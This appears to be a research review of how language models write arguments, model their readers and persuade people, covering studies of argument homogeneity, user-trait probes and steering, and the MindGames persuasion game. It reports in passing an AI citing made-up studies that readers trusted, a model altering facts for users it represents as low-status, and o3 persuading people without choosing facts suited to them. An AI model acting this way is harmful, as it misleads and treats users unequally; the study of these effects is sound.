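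Five post-trained models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays in response to three kinds of prompt. A plain prompt gave the debate question and asked for a "public-facing" essay grounded in evidence and reasoning. A diversity prompt asked for a set of essays that differed as much as possible in their claims, reasons and organisation. A position prompt described the background, tone and main argument of one of the human writers and asked for the essay that person would write.

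### Measuring sameness

A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to one main argument and a list of supporting arguments, which could be reasons, evidence, warrants or qualifications. One of the researchers checked 30 human essays and confirmed that all 30 main arguments and all 134 supporting arguments the model had extracted were in the text. The same model then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate. Its judgments of whether two main arguments shared a core claim matched those of each of two human judges on 93 of 100 pairs.

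An argument is unique if no other in its group shares its core. Large groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated the share of arguments that would be unique in a random sample of *m*:

unique rate = average over arguments *i* of C(*n* − 1 − *dᵢ*, *m* − 1) ÷ C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

Here *n* is the size of the group, *dᵢ* is the number of other arguments that match argument *i*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose nine people write about a question and two of them make the same argument. In a sample of five that includes one of the two, the other is absent half the time (35 ÷ 70), so each of their arguments counts as half unique.

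| | People, *Times* | Models, *Times* | People, *Boston Review* | Models, *Boston Review* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments that are unique | 65.3% | 3.4% | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments that are unique | 41.0% | 9.1% | 42.2% | 16.3% |
| Support paragraphs followed by more support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| Support paragraphs followed by a proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

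The model figures are for the plain prompt. The top row probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. Kim and colleagues picked one representative main argument for each model from several essays, which leaves out the model's less typical answers. Editors who commission a debate also presumably look for people who will disagree, so the human figure reflects the range of views a good editor can assemble more than the range among five people chosen at random.

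The models' memory of the published debates does not seem to explain the result. In the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. All six forums appeared after Gemini's training data ended, but GPT and Claude may have seen four or five of them, so this is only a partial check.

### A debate about cleanliness

One *Times* debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models gave essentially the same answer to the plain prompt: people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility, which anxiety and marketing encourage. Two of the nine human writers took that position. Others called for better education about hand washing, traced the obsession to 19th-century social change and advertising, or argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures.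 One wrote that religious purification is a search for the sacred, and another that rigid control of suburban life is futile because peace comes from accepting mess.

With the diversity prompt, four of the five models produced the hand-washing argument, and four produced the historical one. The arguments about culture, religion and suburban life each came from only one model. Some models also made arguments that none of the nine people made, for example that sterility isolates Americans from each other, or that Americans are careful at home but careless in public.

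Across the *Times* debates, the diversity prompt raised the share of unique main arguments to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, well above the human level. The models can therefore produce a wide range of arguments, though they rarely do so by default. The comparison with humans favours the models, because each model wrote its whole set in one go and could avoid repeating itself, while the human contributors wrote separately. Still, each model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. All five together covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but 68% of those that only one person had made.

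The models' essays also took a strong position less often on yes-or-no questions (63% of those from the plain prompt, compared with 76% of the human essays).

### Reasons and their order

Essays that reach different conclusions give different reasons, so Kim and colleagues compared supporting arguments in 16 *Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. The models still repeated each other's reasons far more than the people did. The diversity prompt raised the models' unique rate only from 9.1% to 22.9%. With the position prompt, a model that took on different writers in turn reached 18.4%, and its reasons matched the human writers' reasons no more often than before.

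The human reasons tended to be more specific. In a debate about cybersecurity, for instance, a person recommended complex passwords and frequent software patches, while MiniMax wrote that security failures create "significant externalities" for the public. In the Mill Street letter, a person might cite the 40 houses, while a model might write that ageing infrastructure poses risks to vulnerable communities.

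General reasons are also easier to reuse on both sides. Kim and colleagues compared essays that took opposite positions in 26 debates. On average, 12.7% of the supporting arguments in model essays had a close match in the opposing essay, compared with 6.5% in human essays. For example, two model essays on child labour in developing countries both warned that bans push children into more dangerous informal work. One still supported Western standards, provided that families received help, while the other opposed them. This is not necessarily bad reasoning, because the same grounds can support different claims when combined with different warrants, but the argument then depends more heavily on the warrant.

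Gemini 3 Flash also labelled each paragraph by its role, such as thesis, support, concession, rebuttal or proposal. Models were more likely than people to open with a thesis, and they moved from support to a proposal more than twice as often. These figures are rough, because two researchers who labelled the same 83 paragraphs agreed exactly on only 54% of them, and Gemini matched their final labels on 51%. Random errors would tend to hide a difference rather than create one, but the models may signpost their proposals more clearly, which would make those paragraphs easier to label and could exaggerate the difference.

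Even so, the essays have a recognisable argument structure. In the 16 debates, the models gave an average of 4.4 supporting arguments per essay, and people gave 4.6. This counts against the view that models produce only sentences that sound right next to each other. It does not show that the reasons support the claims, because the labels depend on what a paragraph appears to do. For example, the false rebuttal about April tests in the Mill Street letter would probably still be labelled a rebuttal.

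### From experience to statistics

The kind of evidence also changes when models write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 28 used it little or not at all to produce text, and the rest relied on it heavily. Heavy users' essays drew less on personal experience and more on statistics, logic and expert opinion than essays written without the model, and contained about half as many pronouns. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without access.

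The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but the participants decided how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have let the model write more. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing how students and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by at least 31% even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

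One of these edits kept an argument's form but broke its logic. A student had written that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, which had instructions to correct only the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The reason after "since" now supports the opposite conclusion. The edit also removed "perhaps". Labels for paragraph roles would not detect the broken logic. This is a single example from a small model, so it is little evidence of how often such errors happen.

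### Whether the arguments are sound

Readers may miss faults in model-written arguments. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, a 2025 study, people rated two texts, one of which cited studies that an AI had made up. Those who preferred this text praised its clear logic and use of evidence.

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students for three years and had them rate answers without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The participants thought the system was good at formal logic and reproducing knowledge, but weak in originality and in dialectical reasoning, which involves working through opposing views. That fits model-written essays that include an objection in the expected place but don't engage deeply with it. However, the group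 was small, and part of the evidence comes from interviews about AI in general.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains expert ratings of 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics and politics. Experts rated how central the disputed point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, and whether the critique's claims are correct. Models wrote 478 of the critiques, and a disproportionate number of these were weak. But the team deliberately included many that automatic judges found hard to assess, so we cannot tell from the ratings how often models argue badly.

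The dataset is more useful as a test of automatic judges. One argument in it claims to derive a moral duty from two plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this objection at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the second introduces the moral claim by declaring her beliefs true. Claude Opus 4 rated the objection at 0.9. This was one of its largest errors, and stronger models generally did better, but it is a reason for caution about any study that uses a model to score the logic of long essays.

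Kim and colleagues used such a judge, one of six automatic evaluators, to rate essays on 15 aspects of argument quality. When a person and a model made the same main argument, the judge favoured the model's essay in 96% of debates. This may mean that the models' essays are better by those standards, or that the judge scores explicit structure and confident wording as good reasoning. None of these studies checks, reason by reason, whether a long model-written argument supports its conclusion.

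### Why the essays are so alike

One explanation is that models fill in learned templates. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing a detail in a writing prompt, such as replacing a boy who pretends to be an astronaut with one who pretends to be a pirate. It then worked out which question each passage answered and checked whether the other text answered the same questions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash often kept the same structure when the content changed, and did so more than people. The comparison included only ten human texts, and it covered stories, obituaries and blog posts, not arguments as such.

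*Argument Collapse* supports the template explanation for essays. The diversity prompt changed what the models argued but left the order of their paragraphs close to the default. However, the models evidently adapted that order to the kind of text, if not to a particular reader. The sequence of thesis, support and proposal made up 5.8% of three-paragraph sequences in the *Times* essays from the plain prompt, but only 0.1% in the *Boston Review* essays. In the *Boston Review* essays, the models followed one rebuttal paragraph with another 52% of the time, compared with 11% in the *Times* essays. *Boston Review* forums open with a lead essay, which the replies can rebut.

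A second possibility is that the models write for a bland imagined reader. The plain prompt specifies only that the essay is for the public. A writer who is good at judging readers but knows nothing about these ones might choose points that few would reject and spell out every step. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) found that arguments by GPT-5 and its successors left fewer premises unstated than human arguments did, which fits this pattern. The sameness of the essays is therefore weak evidence against a reader model. Kim and colleagues' position prompt doesn't resolve the question, because it changes only the writer.

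Neither explanation accounts for the lack of variety as well as post-training does. An ideal predictor of Room for Debate essays would spread its probability over the arguments that contributors make, so repeated sampling would reproduce the human range, including the rare arguments. Preference training can remove that range even when raters are divided. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, argue that the usual method gives too much weight to majority opinions. In its ideal form, the method produces

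new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose that the model is equally likely to write two arguments and that 60% of raters prefer the first. In the standard model of such choices, the difference in reward is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4). If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes the first argument 98% of the time.

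*Argument Collapse* shows that a reward of this kind exists. Three of its six evaluators are reward models, which developers train on people's choices between responses so that they can score new ones. All six evaluators favoured essays with common arguments over essays with rare ones, in 59% to 75% of debates, although one result for human essays could have been due to chance. The preference also appeared when they compared human essays with each other, so a preference for model-written prose can't explain it. Five of the six also clearly preferred a model's essay to a human one with the same main argument. Training towards such scores would push models towards common arguments and a similar way of presenting them. But the result does not show that the developers of these five models used similar scores, or that people reading the essays would agree with the evaluators.

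A direct test of whether post-training makes models' arguments less diverse would compare base models with their post-trained versions on the same debate questions, but *Argument Collapse* includes no base models. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) has the closest comparison for arguments. It measured how repetitive models' arguments about values were and found that, for most models, diversity was slightly lower or about the same after post-training. This gives the post-training explanation only weak support.

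Studies of other kinds of writing found larger losses of variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than their base versions, even when the prompt asked for variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through the stages of post-training. One lost most of its variety while learning from example responses, before any preference training, so raters' preferences cannot be the only cause.

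A comparison of essays would also have to separate variety from incoherence. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base version of Llama-3-8B gave about three times as many distinct kinds of answer as the post-trained version, but the post-trained answers scored about six times higher on quality. When *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only outputs that met a quality threshold, post-training increased diversity.

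## Whether models track what their reader knows

People deciding what to explain can start from what they would have needed explained. A language model's own expectations are a poor guide to what its reader needs explained, and they become poorer as the model improves. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that compare models' predictions with the time people take to read each word. People slow down at words they do not expect, so psychologists predict reading times from a model's surprisal at each word, which is the same quantity as its training loss. In earlier studies, models with a lower loss also explained reading times better. Since about 2022, with larger models and far more training text, models with a lower loss have explained them worse.

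Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. A model can predict the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", but many readers cannot, because they never knew where he was born or have forgotten. An English-speaking child has come across at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models predict proper names much better than readers do, and the gap is wider for larger models. Models also retain the text in their context almost perfectly. When a passage occurs twice, they give the words of the second copy probabilities close to one, while people predict those words much less well. Oh and Linzen call the evidence about memory observational and preliminary, because many of the reading studies did not control what people knew or had to remember.

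Both kinds of memory can mislead the writer of a long argument. In the Mill Street letter, "orthophosphate" may be hard for the householder to understand even if the model handles it easily. If the letter ran to nine pages, the model could still retrieve the March test results from page one after most readers had forgotten them.

Models may still represent what their readers know despite the mismatch. Training rewards a model for predicting "Tupelo" whether or not readers would expect it, but it also rewards the model for predicting that an author will explain a word readers don't know. Only the second prediction depends on what readers know. To fit its text to its readers, a model therefore needs information about them that it cannot get from the probability it assigns to a word.

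### Style, reader type and running record

In his 1984 account of audience design, the sociolinguist Allan Bell argued that speakers vary their style mainly in response to their audience. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) summarises the kinds of listener he distinguished. Addressees are the people a speaker talks to, auditors are others the speaker accepts as part of the audience, and overhearers are outside it. A letter to the editor about Mill Street is addressed to the editor, but its author writes mostly for the newspaper's readers, who are auditors.

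In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) propose three parts that a person's, rather than a machine's, picture of a listener might contain. *Identity* covers traits such as age and dialect, which affect what wording suits the listener. *Fidelity* is how reliably the listener connects wording with meaning, and is low for someone still learning the language. *Knowledge* is a single number for how knowledgeable the speaker believes the listener to be, so it cannot record that a reader knows what orthophosphate is but not why the dose matters. Wu and Cai keep knowledge separate from common ground, which is what two people both know and know that they share. They hold all three parts fixed and leave it to other theories to explain how a speaker updates them.

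These distinctions help separate three abilities in a language model. A model may match its style to an audience named in the prompt. It may infer the type of reader from clues, such as a masthead or the wording of a question. Or it may keep track of what this particular reader knows by now, including what the text has explained and what the reader has misunderstood.

The speech act formula shows what a running record adds. With the numbers used earlier, an author defines "orthophosphate" for a newspaper reader 86% of the time, because the definition raises the probability that the reader grasps the meaning from 2% to 90%. Suppose the letter has given the definition and now uses the word again. The reader starts at 90%, so a second definition adds no information and only its cost of 2 counts. The probability of defining the word falls to

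*e*⁻² ÷ (1 + *e*⁻²) ≈ 12%

which is the figure for an engineer. A model that had only worked out that its readers were newspaper readers would stay at 86% and define the word again. A simple habit of defining each term once would also prevent this. A good test therefore has the reader learn about the term in a less predictable way, for instance from a neighbour who works at the waterworks.

Even people may adapt to a listener without a dedicated mental model of that listener. Wu and Cai discuss a rival account in which speakers adapt through ordinary memory, because the listener reminds them of words and topics they associate with that person. The same alternative applies to every result below.

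### Writing for a named audience

The task is easiest for a model when the prompt states who the reader is. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave four assistants from 2025 the same 98 scientific questions, each with an answer written by an expert. The assistants had to rewrite each answer for five readers: a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. One assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was tested both with and without extended thinking.

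The researchers chose three measures after watching 16 people, mostly from research backgrounds, use a slider to adjust the complexity of a chatbot's answers. Jargon is the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar English words. Information is the number of separate facts, as counted by another model. Length is the number of characters. Each measure should rise at every step from the college student to the senior researcher. The table shows how often jargon rose.

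| Model | College student to junior PhD | Junior to senior PhD | Senior PhD to postdoc | Postdoc to senior researcher | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 99% | 89% | 78% | 77% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 84% | 71% | 55% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99% | 69% | 51% | 60% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 57% | 65% | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 54% | 55% | 28% | 5% |

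Five versions in random order would be ranked correctly only once in 120 times, so even the low scores in the last column reflect some control. Panigrahi and August describe a score of 51% on the information measure as close to chance, but that would be true only if the score measured one step between readers instead of four in a row. All the models clearly separated the college student from the junior PhD student. They were much worse at separating the more advanced readers, and GPT-5.1 usually used less jargon for the senior researcher than for the postdoc.

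This failure is weaker evidence against a reader model than it looks, because a senior researcher probably doesn't need a more technical answer than a postdoc in the same field. When the researchers used audiences that differ more, from a child to an expert, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking ranked jargon correctly for 80% of the questions. GPT-5.1 did so for only 18%, so vague audience labels do not fully explain the failure.

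The measures also do not capture much of what a reader needs. "Orthophosphate" counts as jargon whether or not a definition follows it. Length rose at all four steps for 77% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model, but a text can become longer because it explains more. In one pair of answers, Claude's version for the postdoc was longer than the one for the senior PhD student because it explained "meta-reason" in simple language. Wu and Cai's model predicts no fixed direction for length, since its speakers say more as a listener becomes less able to follow, but only until extra words stop helping. The experiment is therefore good evidence that assistants change their style for a named audience, but it does not test whether they explain what that audience would not understand.

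Assistants respond even to an audience they are not addressing. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo had copies of GPT-5.2 debate with each other whether AI is conscious, in 100 sessions. When the prompt mentioned an audience of university researchers who were not monitoring the debate, the messages were longer. When it said people were monitoring and evaluating the copies, their vocabulary variety grew by 24% to 25% over the debate, compared with 18% when the audience was only listening. Vocabulary variety depends partly on text length. Neither measure concerns what the researchers knew, so this result is only about style.

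### Picking up the other speaker's style

In conversation, people drift towards each other's way of speaking, which linguists call convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether models do the same. In everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, they had a model replace one of the two speakers from the sixth turn onwards, then compared its replies with the original speaker's and with lines drawn at random from the same collection.

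One measure was similarity in length:

similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the reply and of the turn before it. A 30-word reply to a 10-word turn scores 0.5. The other measures covered function words such as pronouns and articles, shared proper names, and the share of words in the reply that were new.

The study included eight Gemma and Llama models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, which gives 48 combinations of model and collection. On every measure, the models' replies resembled the preceding turn more than random lines did in most combinations. Models matched the other speaker's length more closely than people did in 30 of the 48 combinations, and they reused more of the other speaker's words in 38. Base models generally converged more than instruction-tuned ones, whose replies were often closer to human behaviour, except that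 they repeated proper names too often.

Next-word prediction alone therefore teaches a model to adapt its style to another speaker, and instruction tuning mostly reduces this tendency. But a model can copy someone's style without any idea of what that person knows, and copying can even make its explanations worse. If a householder sees "orthophosphate" on a water bill and uses the word in a question, a model that copies their style would repeat the word without explaining it.

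Human convergence may also be largely automatic, but part of it depends on who the listener is. In one experiment that Wu and Cai describe, Mandarin speakers played a picture-naming game with a recorded partner. They adopted the partner's names more often when they believed the partner was a child or a non-native speaker rather than a native adult. Blevins and colleagues did not vary what the model was told about the other speaker. If they changed only that information and kept the conversation the same, they could tell whether a model adapts to a person or only to the preceding words.

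### Asking and guessing

An assistant that is unsure what its user knows can ask. In 2023 Omar Shaikh and colleagues studied how people establish common ground, such as by asking what someone means or confirming that they have understood. They found that models continuing existing dialogues did this less often than people, and mostly wrote as if the common ground were already there. Training on preference data made the models do it even less. Raters who compare single replies may prefer a direct answer over a question about what they already know, even when the question would lead to a better explanation later.

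A model that doesn't ask what its reader knows has to guess from the wording of the request. People in Panigrahi and August's slider study also used an ordinary chatbot to explore a subject they knew little about. Thirteen of the 16 found the complexity of its answers inconsistent, and seven eventually told it what level they wanted.

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested how consistently GPT-4o judges a person's expertise from a single question. The model placed the person asking at one of five levels from novice to expert, or answered "unknown". Over five runs with a simple prompt, its agreement with itself was 41 on one set of questions and 31 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. We can learn little from these scores about how well the model judges real users, because the questions came from test collections with no real user behind them. A novice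 can copy a technical question from a website, so "unknown" is often the sensible answer. GPT-4o gave that answer for 28% of the first set and 83% of the second.

Cao and Huang then built a system that questions the user before answering. It learned what to ask by training on simulated users, whose knowledge the researchers limited by hiding parts of a map of the topic. After asking an average of 1.2 questions, it estimated users' expertise nearly three times as accurately as before. This suggests that much of the difficulty arises because models lack information and tend not to ask for it, and not only because they cannot use what users reveal.

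### A chatbot's picture of its user

A model's behaviour alone does not show whether it has inferred anything about its user or only responded to the words of a question. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open assistant. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself role-played thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social and economic status. The researchers added an unfinished sentence to each, such as "I think the education level of this user is", and trained probes to predict the user's attribute from the activations at the sentence's last token. On new conversations of the same kind, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

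Prompting the model to name a trait may lead it to infer something it otherwise would not. The researchers therefore trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, where the model was about to answer an ordinary request. These probes were right 91% to 96% of the time, so the information was present even without the prompt. They also worked better for steering. The researchers added each probe's direction to the activations in ten layers while the model answered 30 questions per trait, and GPT-4 judged which of two answers suited which kind of user. It matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions with the second set of probes, compared with 80% to 93% with the first.

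The model's representation of the user could affect the facts it gave as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set this representation to low status, it said that there were no direct flights. The representation did affect what the model wrote, but in a way that served the reader badly.

The evidence that the picture is accurate is weaker. In conversations with 19 real people, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. But all 19 had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Guessing "adult woman with a college education" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, so the 78% is little evidence that the model could tell these users apart.

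Later work casts doubt on probes trained with artificial users. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied three newer assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user, such as education, income and how sophisticated the user's reasoning was. They then trained a small link between two copies of the model. The link compressed the activations of the copy that read the conversation into 128 numbers. The other copy received only these numbers and a question about the user. Training adjusted the link until the second copy gave the same answers as a model that had read the conversation.

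In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the 128 numbers towards a different value of a user trait flipped 78% of the model's answers about that trait. Doing the same with the original activations flipped 21%, and a random push flipped 13%. Pushing the 128 numbers for one trait also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12, so the traits were not neatly separate.

Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on users who had stated a trait outright or dropped an obvious hint. On a scale from 0 to 1, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar users but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored about 0.7 there. How a model processes a statement like "I never went to college" is therefore a poor guide to how it forms an impression from an ordinary chat. However, the scores on natural conversations measure agreement with the model's own answers,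 so they cannot show whether its impressions of users are correct.

All three assistants also represented different users in very similar ways. On average, they represented the user as a European man with a middle income and no political leanings, though they were not very confident of these traits. This somewhat supports the idea that models write for a bland imagined reader when they know little about the real one.

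### From demographics to expertise

Age and income are at best indirect clues to what somebody knows. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of expertise itself in three small instruction-tuned models. They wrote one set of sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and another like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The difference between the average activations for the two sets is the expertise vector **e**. A user's expertise score is then

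score = **h** · **e** ÷ ‖**e**‖

where **h** is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The score measures how far the activation points in the expert direction.

The researchers collected 2,000 questions from 20 occupations and added a line about the user, as in "How do you reverse a linked list? For reference, I'm a developer." For nearly every occupation, the score was higher when the user's job matched the question than when the job was in an unrelated field. The score therefore depends on the combination of job and subject, which makes it closer to a representation of what the reader knows than to one of a fixed trait such as education. Steering the models towards **e** made their answers harder to read, with longer sentences and rarer words, and steering them away from it made the answers easier to read.

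The vector may simply mark text that sounds expert, without representing what the user knows, because "developer" and "linked list" often occur together. The vector also affected judgements about other people. When the models judged from a résumé whether to hire a job applicant, adding the vector raised Gemma-2-2B's rate of positive answers from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. A general representation of competence could still be part of how a model represents its reader, just as models seem to track story characters' beliefs with mechanisms that are not specific to beliefs. But steering with the vector does not show that the model distinguishes the reader from other people in the text.

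The score also changed with facts that should not matter, such as the user's income or race, and the direction of the change differed between models. The difficulty of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. Some of the information about the user that the probes detect in a model therefore has little visible effect on its writing, at least on this measure.

### Keeping up with one reader

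These pictures describe types of reader. Chen and colleagues tracked the pictures they studied from turn to turn, but only as evidence accumulated about fixed traits. A reader's knowledge changes as they read, partly because of the text. Holmov and colleagues leave to future work how a model's picture develops over a long interaction.

The closest work on tracking something that changes deals with users' requests rather than their knowledge. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examines how eight instruction-tuned models represent what a user currently wants after the user changes a request, such as from a hotel in the north of a town to one in the south. The study points out that the old value can remain represented at the place where it entered the conversation, even though it is no longer valid. A model that tracked what its reader knows would also have to distinguish the current state from earlier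 ones. The reader's knowledge would be harder to infer, because users state their requests but seldom list what they have understood.

A version of the false belief task with the reader in Maxi's place would test this directly. Suppose a user mistakenly says that orthophosphate takes the lead out of the water and, several turns later, asks why Mill Street still needs new pipes. A model that keeps a running record of what the user believes should correct the mistake, because the question follows from it. A model that has only identified the user as a householder would give an explanation suited to householders in general. In a control conversation where the user describes the chemical correctly, the model should not make the correction. Researchers could then copy the activations at the user's remark from one conversation into the other to see whether the later answer changes. The test would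 cover only what the reader knows, but a persuader also has to find out what the reader values.

The reader of a long essay does not reply, so a model's record of what the reader knows would have to come from the text itself. The record would also have to account for the reader's forgetting, which a transformer's memory does not imitate. To test this, one could define a term on page one, use it again on either page two or page nine, and measure whether the model is more likely to add a reminder after the longer gap.

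It is also uncertain how much of the evidence reflects next-word prediction. The experiments on named audiences and on how models represent the user all used post-trained assistants. The only direct comparison with base models here, by Blevins and colleagues, is about style. Pretraining may well account for the other results, but these studies do not establish that.

Researchers could test this with Fuentes and Mueller's method, because computing the expertise vector requires only sentences and activations. They could give a base model two openings of the Mill Street letter that differ only in a line saying who will read it. If the score were higher for the engineers, and steering along the vector made a definition of "orthophosphate" less likely, then next-word prediction would have taught the model at least to infer a type of reader. Repeating the measurement on snapshots from pretraining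 would show whether this ability appears late, as sensitivity to characters' beliefs does.

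## Whether persuading people depends on modelling them

Some arguments work on almost anyone, so persuading a reader is weak evidence of having modelled them. Moore and colleagues therefore designed MindGames, a game that a persuader can rarely win without finding out what one particular target knows and wants.

### Facts to reveal and facts to withhold

The persuader and the target discuss three proposals by text message. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as the speed of AI development or public trust in AI, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The persuader wins if the target ends up choosing the persuader's favourite proposal.

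A smaller version, using invented proposals for Mill Street, shows the difficulty. The target wants only two things, safer water and lower bills. It scores each proposal by adding 1 for every improvement it knows about and subtracting 1 for every harm. At the start it doesn't know the four facts marked "hidden".

| Proposal | Water safety | Water bills | Score at first | Score after two facts | Score with all facts |
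|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safer (hidden) | No change | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Safer (hidden) | Lower (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Less safe (hidden) | Lower | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wants A, and the target begins with C. If the persuader reveals only that A makes the water safer, A and C tie, and the target keeps its earlier favourite. So the persuader also has to reveal that C makes the water less safe. But if the persuader then reveals both facts about B as well, the target switches to B and stays there, since nobody can take a fact back. The facts about A and C would not persuade a target who cared only about bills.

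In the full game, two of the nine facts have to come out, two have to stay hidden and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that the remaining draws include both necessary ones. The result peaks at 7.5% with six facts.

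The target in the first experiment was a program that followed the scoring rule exactly. It answered truthfully when the persuader asked what it knew or liked, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one condition, but had to ask in the other.

### When the targets were people

The second experiment replaced the program with people, who received an assigned set of values and a small payment for choosing in line with them. In the third, the human targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders won.

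| Target | People, target's states hidden | o3, target's states hidden | People, target's states shown | o3, target's states shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

The figures for the program come from about 200 games per condition for both o3 and the 124 human persuaders. The later experiments were much smaller. The researchers recruited 152 and 79 people and kept only 184 and 146 games, mainly because many targets' first choices did not fit their assigned or estimated values. The 94% comes from only 18 games. With human targets, o3 clearly beat human persuaders only when it could see the target's states. Its lead when those states were hidden could be due to chance.

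Moore and colleagues conclude that a persuader can succeed with people without planning with a causal theory of mind. Their best evidence is a replay, in which they worked out what the program would have chosen after reading the same messages as the human targets. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3's messages persuaded 51% of the people but would have succeeded with the program in only 2% of games. The human persuaders' messages persuaded 34% of the people and would also have succeeded with the program in only 2% of games. So the human persuaders, like o3, did not succeed by choosing the right facts for the target, although the first experiment had shown that some people can do this.

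The targets' final choices always served their assigned values at least as well as the program's choices would have, and in 19% of games they served them better. The small table suggests how this can happen. Proposal A is better for the target than C, so a person who trusts the persuader and switches will gain, even without hearing the facts the program would need to switch. A person may also oblige the persuader when two proposals look equally good, whereas the program keeps its original choice.

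These results are good evidence that success at persuading people is a poor measure of whether a model has worked out what each of them thinks. They don't show that o3 can't work it out. That claim depends on the games against the program, where o3's 6% has more than one possible explanation.

### Whether the model failed to ask

A persuader that uses information about a target well could still lose because it never asks for any. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model that showed the same pattern. They ran 20 games with each of several versions of the instructions for the hidden condition. A hint that the model might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help it win. Adding an example of a successful game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. When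 the model had to choose explicitly at each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of the time, about as often as when it could see the target's states from the start.

So o1-preview could use what the target told it but had trouble deciding to ask for it. By contrast, the new instructions made models without training in step-by-step reasoning ask more questions but not win more games.

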